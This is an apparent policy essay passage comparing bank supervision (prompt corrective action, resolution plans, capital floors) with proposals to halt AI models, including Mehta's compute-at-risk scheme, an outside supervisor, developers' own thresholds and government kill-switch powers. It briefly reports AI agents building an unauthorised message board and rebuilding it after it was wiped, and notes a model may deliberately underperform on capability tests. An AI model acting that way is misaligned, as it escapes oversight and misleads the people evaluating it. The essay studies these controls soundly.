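Counting bond losses would have given an earlier warning, but it would also have lowered the capital ratios of many banks that had no need to sell their bonds. The danger to a bank depended on whether its depositors were likely to leave, which the capital categories do not measure.

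### Resolution plans and bridge banks

Prompt corrective action sets when officials must act, while a resolution plan covers what they would do. Since 2010 American law has required the largest bank groups to file plans for their own rapid and orderly failure. The plans list the services other people depend on, the subsidiaries that provide them and the money each subsidiary would need. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC can jointly reject a plan as not credible and then demand more capital or restrict the group's growth. In April 2016 they rejected the plans of five of the eight largest American banks. That December they barred Wells Fargo, which had not fixed its plan, from buying non-bank companies until it did.

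Essential services can continue if the FDIC sets up a bridge bank. The law exempts a bridge bank from most of the restrictions tied to the capital categories because it is meant to keep running without private capital.

Credit Suisse had a restructuring plan that its supervisor, FINMA, had praised, and in March 2023 FINMA had an order ready to carry it out. But Swiss law did not oblige officials to sign the order, and once they had a buyer, they preferred a sale to a restructuring that would have brought in no cash. When no rule requires officials to use a plan, it is only one of their options in a crisis, and an untested plan looks riskier than the others.

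Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a standard for AI that would expose this weakness. Each developer would have to show that someone has used the power to stop a system, or has tested that power under independent observation, or else admit that nobody has done either. Mehta includes shutdown plans, modeled on those of banks, in his scheme for AI, partly because writing one would reveal hidden dependencies before a crisis.

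Some of those dependencies are inside the customers' own organisations. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 82 per cent of organisations had discovered unapproved AI agents at work, while only a fifth had a procedure for shutting down old ones. The researchers treat the figures as rough because a vendor of control tools paid for the survey. They recommend a register that gives every agent a named owner, a written purpose, limited permissions and an expiry date. A hospital with such a register could tell within hours what a halt would interrupt.

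### A capital ratio for AI

The closest imitation of the bank rules is Mehta's scheme for the models that developers use internally, before or instead of releasing them. It has three measures:

- *Compute-at-risk* multiplies the computing power used to train a model by scores between 0 and 1 for its autonomy and its reach into other systems.
- *Red-team hours* count the time experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, with more weight for independent testers and those with fuller access.
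- *Robustness* scores, from 0 to 1, how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

Worse results bring tighter controls, much as riskier assets bring higher capital requirements. Mehta works through an invented model, which testers have examined for 1,680 hours:

| Testers | Hours | Weight for independence | Weight for access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
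| Hired outside testers | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

A model in the highest risk tier needs at least 1,000 hours, so this one falls short. The developer would have to cut the model off from most outside networks, stop it from writing to the company's software pipeline, add no users or tools, and submit to an independent evaluation.

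The weights stop the developer from passing on its existing 1,200 hours alone. But it could make up the missing 412 weighted hours with about 1,370 more hours by its own staff, without any extra independent testing, or with 412 hours by a government institute with full access. A developer that wanted to avoid outsiders would use its own staff, unless the rule capped the share that its own team could contribute. The hours also measure effort, and Mehta accepts that a heavily tested model may be no safer. He presents the weights and floors as placeholders that a pilot would have to adjust.

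The scheme is better defended against developers who hide information. If a developer will not say exactly what its model can do, the scheme assumes the worst plausible value. In the example, the best estimate of compute-at-risk is 3.15 × 10^25 weighted operations, below the top tier's threshold of 5 × 10^25. But because the developer only partly disclosed its model's tools, the scheme uses the cautious estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 and puts the model in the top tier.

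Another problem is that the autonomy score compares each model with the most autonomous one anywhere. If a rival built a model twice as autonomous as the current leader, a model's score of 0.7 would fall to 0.35 and its compute-at-risk would halve, although the model itself had not changed. Mehta sees the moving scale as an advantage, since developers cannot time their releases around a fixed line. But it also means that a dangerous model can pass because a rival's is more autonomous.

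Banks have gamed their version of this system by choosing favourable assumptions in their risk models. In response, international rules set a floor on the risk-weighted assets a bank can use. If the standard method gives 100 and the bank's own model gives 50, the bank must use at least 72.5. Mehta similarly suggests scoring AI models with a standard table and having developers publish that result alongside their own.

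A government coordinator would decide how strict the controls are at any time. It would have to respond publicly to an index of how fast AI capabilities are rising, but could depart from the index if it gave reasons. This leaves more room for forbearance than the bank rule, under which exceptions need a second agency's agreement and have an expiry date.

Developers whose failure or compromise would do the widest damage would form a separate "systemically important" tier and face stricter controls across the whole company. Official labels of this kind can change with governments. In 2023 American regulators tightened how they designate risky firms outside banking, and in 2026 they proposed reversing part of that change. Mehta would start with a voluntary pilot, because no American agency can currently make developers take part.

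### An outside supervisor who can stop a run

Rosenbacke and colleagues rely more on human judgment than on a ratio. They want an independent team inside each frontier developer, with the same access as employees and the authority to halt a short, published list of actions. The list would include starting a training run above a set amount of computing power, releasing a model above a set capability level, and letting agents operate outside a sandbox. A concern would go first to a named senior manager, then to the board, then to an outside body, with a time limit at each step.

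Computing power is the easiest of these triggers to measure, but a developer could keep a run just under the threshold. Capability has to be measured with tests, and a model may deliberately underperform on them. Rosenbacke and colleagues also expect developers to bargain over the list until it never applies, or to add exceptions for the parts that matter. Still, all three actions are new steps, so stopping one would usually leave existing customers' service unchanged.

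Their rules on waivers address forbearance directly. The supervisor could impose a short emergency stop, which only the outside body could extend, and the developer would have the right to a fast appeal. Anyone who overrode a stop would have to give their name and a reason, and the supervisor would also have to record its own decisions not to act, for review. If supervisors recorded their doubts honestly, a log of these decisions would expose leniency much sooner than at banks, where inquiries revealed it years later.

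The proposal also includes two published clocks, which show how long a model took to build and how long independent experts took to check it. Suppose each model takes four months to build and six to check, and the experts can check only one at a time. When the developer finishes its third model, in month 12, the experts have finished checking the first and are two months into the second. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this backlog review debt. They do not think the two durations prove anything about safety, so each developer would also publish in advance which checks it must complete before taking the next step.

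Such a system could begin as a contract between developers, as bank supervision once did between banks. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks examined one another through their clearing house and could expel a member that failed inspection. But a contract is weakest when the stakes are highest, because a developer facing an expensive stop could withdraw or move the work abroad. A stop that bound only the first company to sign would also help its rivals. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want the stops to take effect only when enough developers have signed, and they think lasting supervision will need a law.

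### Developers' own thresholds

Anthropic's history illustrates how competition can weaken a safety commitment. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, included commitments to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced them with safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If two evenly matched developers both followed that policy, neither would pause.

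A company that writes its own trigger also runs the tests, judges the results and decides when to change the rule. A bank in that position would choose its own minimum capital and could lower it in a bad year. Anthropic's 2023 pledge might still have been useful to outsiders, who could see when the company abandoned it. They would learn less from a company that had never set a threshold.

Developers sometimes stop without a rule. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models twice in 2026, after incidents. A trigger would be more useful if it stopped a company before an incident, when managers have less reason to stop on their own.

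### Powers to order a halt

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for government powers that his company could not change. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares AI models to aircraft, which must pass tests before they fly. Qualified third parties would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release if it found the risk unacceptable.

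Congress has considered stronger and weaker versions. In July 2026, House members proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let officials order developers to shut down models that endanger human life or the economy. In September, a bipartisan group of senators debated a power to block the release of unsafe models, though companies could challenge a block in federal court. CNA reported in late October that Congress had left for the election without advancing the Senate proposal.

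In a 15 October letter to California's governor, Anthropic said the government should be able to ask a court to block a model when a review finds a serious risk. The company opposed any requirement to build a switch that could shut down an entire model. It preferred narrower measures, such as disabling one agent or cutting off one customer, which it said would work better.

Narrow measures do less harm to other customers, and the June dispute over Fable 5 ended with one, a new filter on one kind of request. The Hugging Face incident suggests that narrow measures may not be enough. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI wiped the message board that its agents had set up without permission, and the agents built another within days of the tests restarting. If the fault is in the model, switching off one agent leaves every other copy with the same fault. Anthropic also had a commercial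 interest in narrow measures, since it was about to sell shares whose value depended on its models staying available.

California's proposal falls between these positions. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu Agency report, describes a state paper of 16 November that recommends letting officials halt a model at once if they have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The developer could ask a court to suspend the order, but it would stay in force in the meantime. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order when the danger passed, and investigate afterwards. California does not yet have this power.

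The proposals give different answers to the four questions:

| Proposal | Can anyone measure the trigger? | Can the developer game it? | Who may waive it? | Do services continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety measures for internal models | Partly; autonomy and reach need judgement | Yes, for example with more in-house testing | The coordinator, with public reasons | Mostly, because the controls fall on internal use |
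| Outside supervisor | Computing power yes, capability less well | Yes, by weakening the list in the contract | The outside body, on the record | Yes, if only new steps stop |
| A developer's own thresholds | By its own tests | Easily | The developer | Yes, since the developer chooses what to stop |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Harm to life or the economy is a broad test | It can dispute the danger | The officials who hold the power | Not for users of the model that stops |
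| California's emergency halt | Only by weighing evidence | It can withhold evidence, though licensed outside testers would limit this | Officials, with courts able to suspend an order | As far as the least restrictive measure allows |
| Court order before release | Only by weighing evidence | It can present its tests selectively | A judge, or officials who never apply | Yes, because customers do not have the model yet |

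As reported, the halt powers all allow officials to order a halt, but none requires them to. They would supply the power that American officials lacked in July, which limited their response to OpenAI, but the incentives to delay would remain. The bank rule, by contrast, made closure the default and required written reasons for anything else. An AI law could likewise stop a release a fixed number of days after licensed testers reported that the model had failed a defined test, unless two agencies signed a statement that it was safe to continue.

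### False alarms

Automatic rules lead to mistakes that a sensible official might avoid. GAO describes a trade-off for regulators between acting against a sound bank and missing one that will fail. Prompt corrective action rarely affects sound banks, because its strongest trigger comes so late. Earlier triggers affect more of them. GAO found that a large rise in a bank's bad loans (one standard deviation) increased its chance of failing within a year from about 2.8 to 7.8 per cent. A rule that closed every bank with a 7.8 per cent chance of failing would close about twelve that would have survived for each one that would have failed.

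AI tests would have the same problem if dangerous models were rare. Suppose 5 models in 100 are dangerous, and a test flags nine in ten of those but also one in ten of the safe ones. On average it flags 4.5 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged models are safe.

An automatic halt may still be acceptable even if most halts turn out to be unnecessary. If about 32 per cent of flagged models are dangerous, and a dangerous model has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm worth 1,000 in the next three months, the expected harm from leaving a flagged model on is about 32. A halt that does harm worth 10 is then the better choice. If the possible harm is only 200, the expected harm falls to about 6, and the halt does more harm than it prevents. An automatic rule therefore suits only the most serious dangers, unless the first step it requires does little harm.

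Bank law starts with mild measures. An undercapitalised bank has to stop growing and write a plan to restore its capital, and closure is the last resort. An AI supervisor might similarly require a few weeks of further testing before release, then impose restrictions on users, and order withdrawal only if the model fails again. This approach depends on the danger growing slowly enough to allow several steps, which is less certain for AI than for a bank with bad property loans.

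Strict triggers also change how people behave before a trigger is reached. Some officials and industry representatives told GAO that investors avoid putting money into a weak bank because closure would wipe them out, so the rule can hasten the bank's failure. One industry group complained that banks cannot use their capital cushions in a downturn, which is when they need them. Investors might likewise pull out of an AI developer that was close to a threshold, leaving it with less money for the safeguards that could move it back to safety.

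### Abuse by governments

Officials can also misuse a halt power. Mehta warns that they could punish companies they dislike, use safety reports to spy on developers' capabilities, or demand hidden access to models. He would restrict what officials may do with the reports, keep model weights and users' data out of them, let courts review important decisions, and make the powers expire unless legislators renew them. Amodei wants the power to block models limited to the four dangers he names, with protection against political favouritism. The June order against his company came without a published condition, which shows why a developer might want one.

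A published trigger gives a company some protection, because an official cannot easily halt a model that passed the stated test while approving a rival's model that failed it. But as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, rules move discretion into choosing, measuring and checking the trigger. A government hostile to one developer could choose a test that only that developer's models were likely to fail.

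Bank law gives regulators the least discretion where the consequences are most severe. After notice and a chance for a hearing, they can treat a bank with unsafe practices as if its capital were one category lower, but they cannot use this power to put it in the lowest category, which depends only on the 2 per cent capital threshold. The AI proposals do the reverse. Numbers trigger the mildest controls in Mehta's scheme, while a total shutdown under the House bill or California's paper would depend on an official's judgement of the evidence. This is hard to avoid until somebody finds a measure for AI that is as informative as the 2 per cent threshold is for a bank.

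Courts can supply some of the missing discipline, and the proposals differ mainly on whether a judge should act before or after the halt. Suppose a judge needs ten days to rule and, as in the earlier example, a three-month halt causes a loss of 10 while three months of a real danger causes an expected loss of 20. Stopping the model for ten days then causes a loss of about 1.1 whether or not the officials are right. Leaving it on causes a loss of about 2.2 if they are right and none if they are wrong. Stopping it first is therefore better if their evidence holds up more than half the time. If the harm could be ten times greater, they would need to be right only about one time in twenty, and California's approach of halting first would be better even if officials were often mistaken. An official who used the power against political enemies would be right less often than that, and the company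 would lose its customers for ten days before the court ruled.
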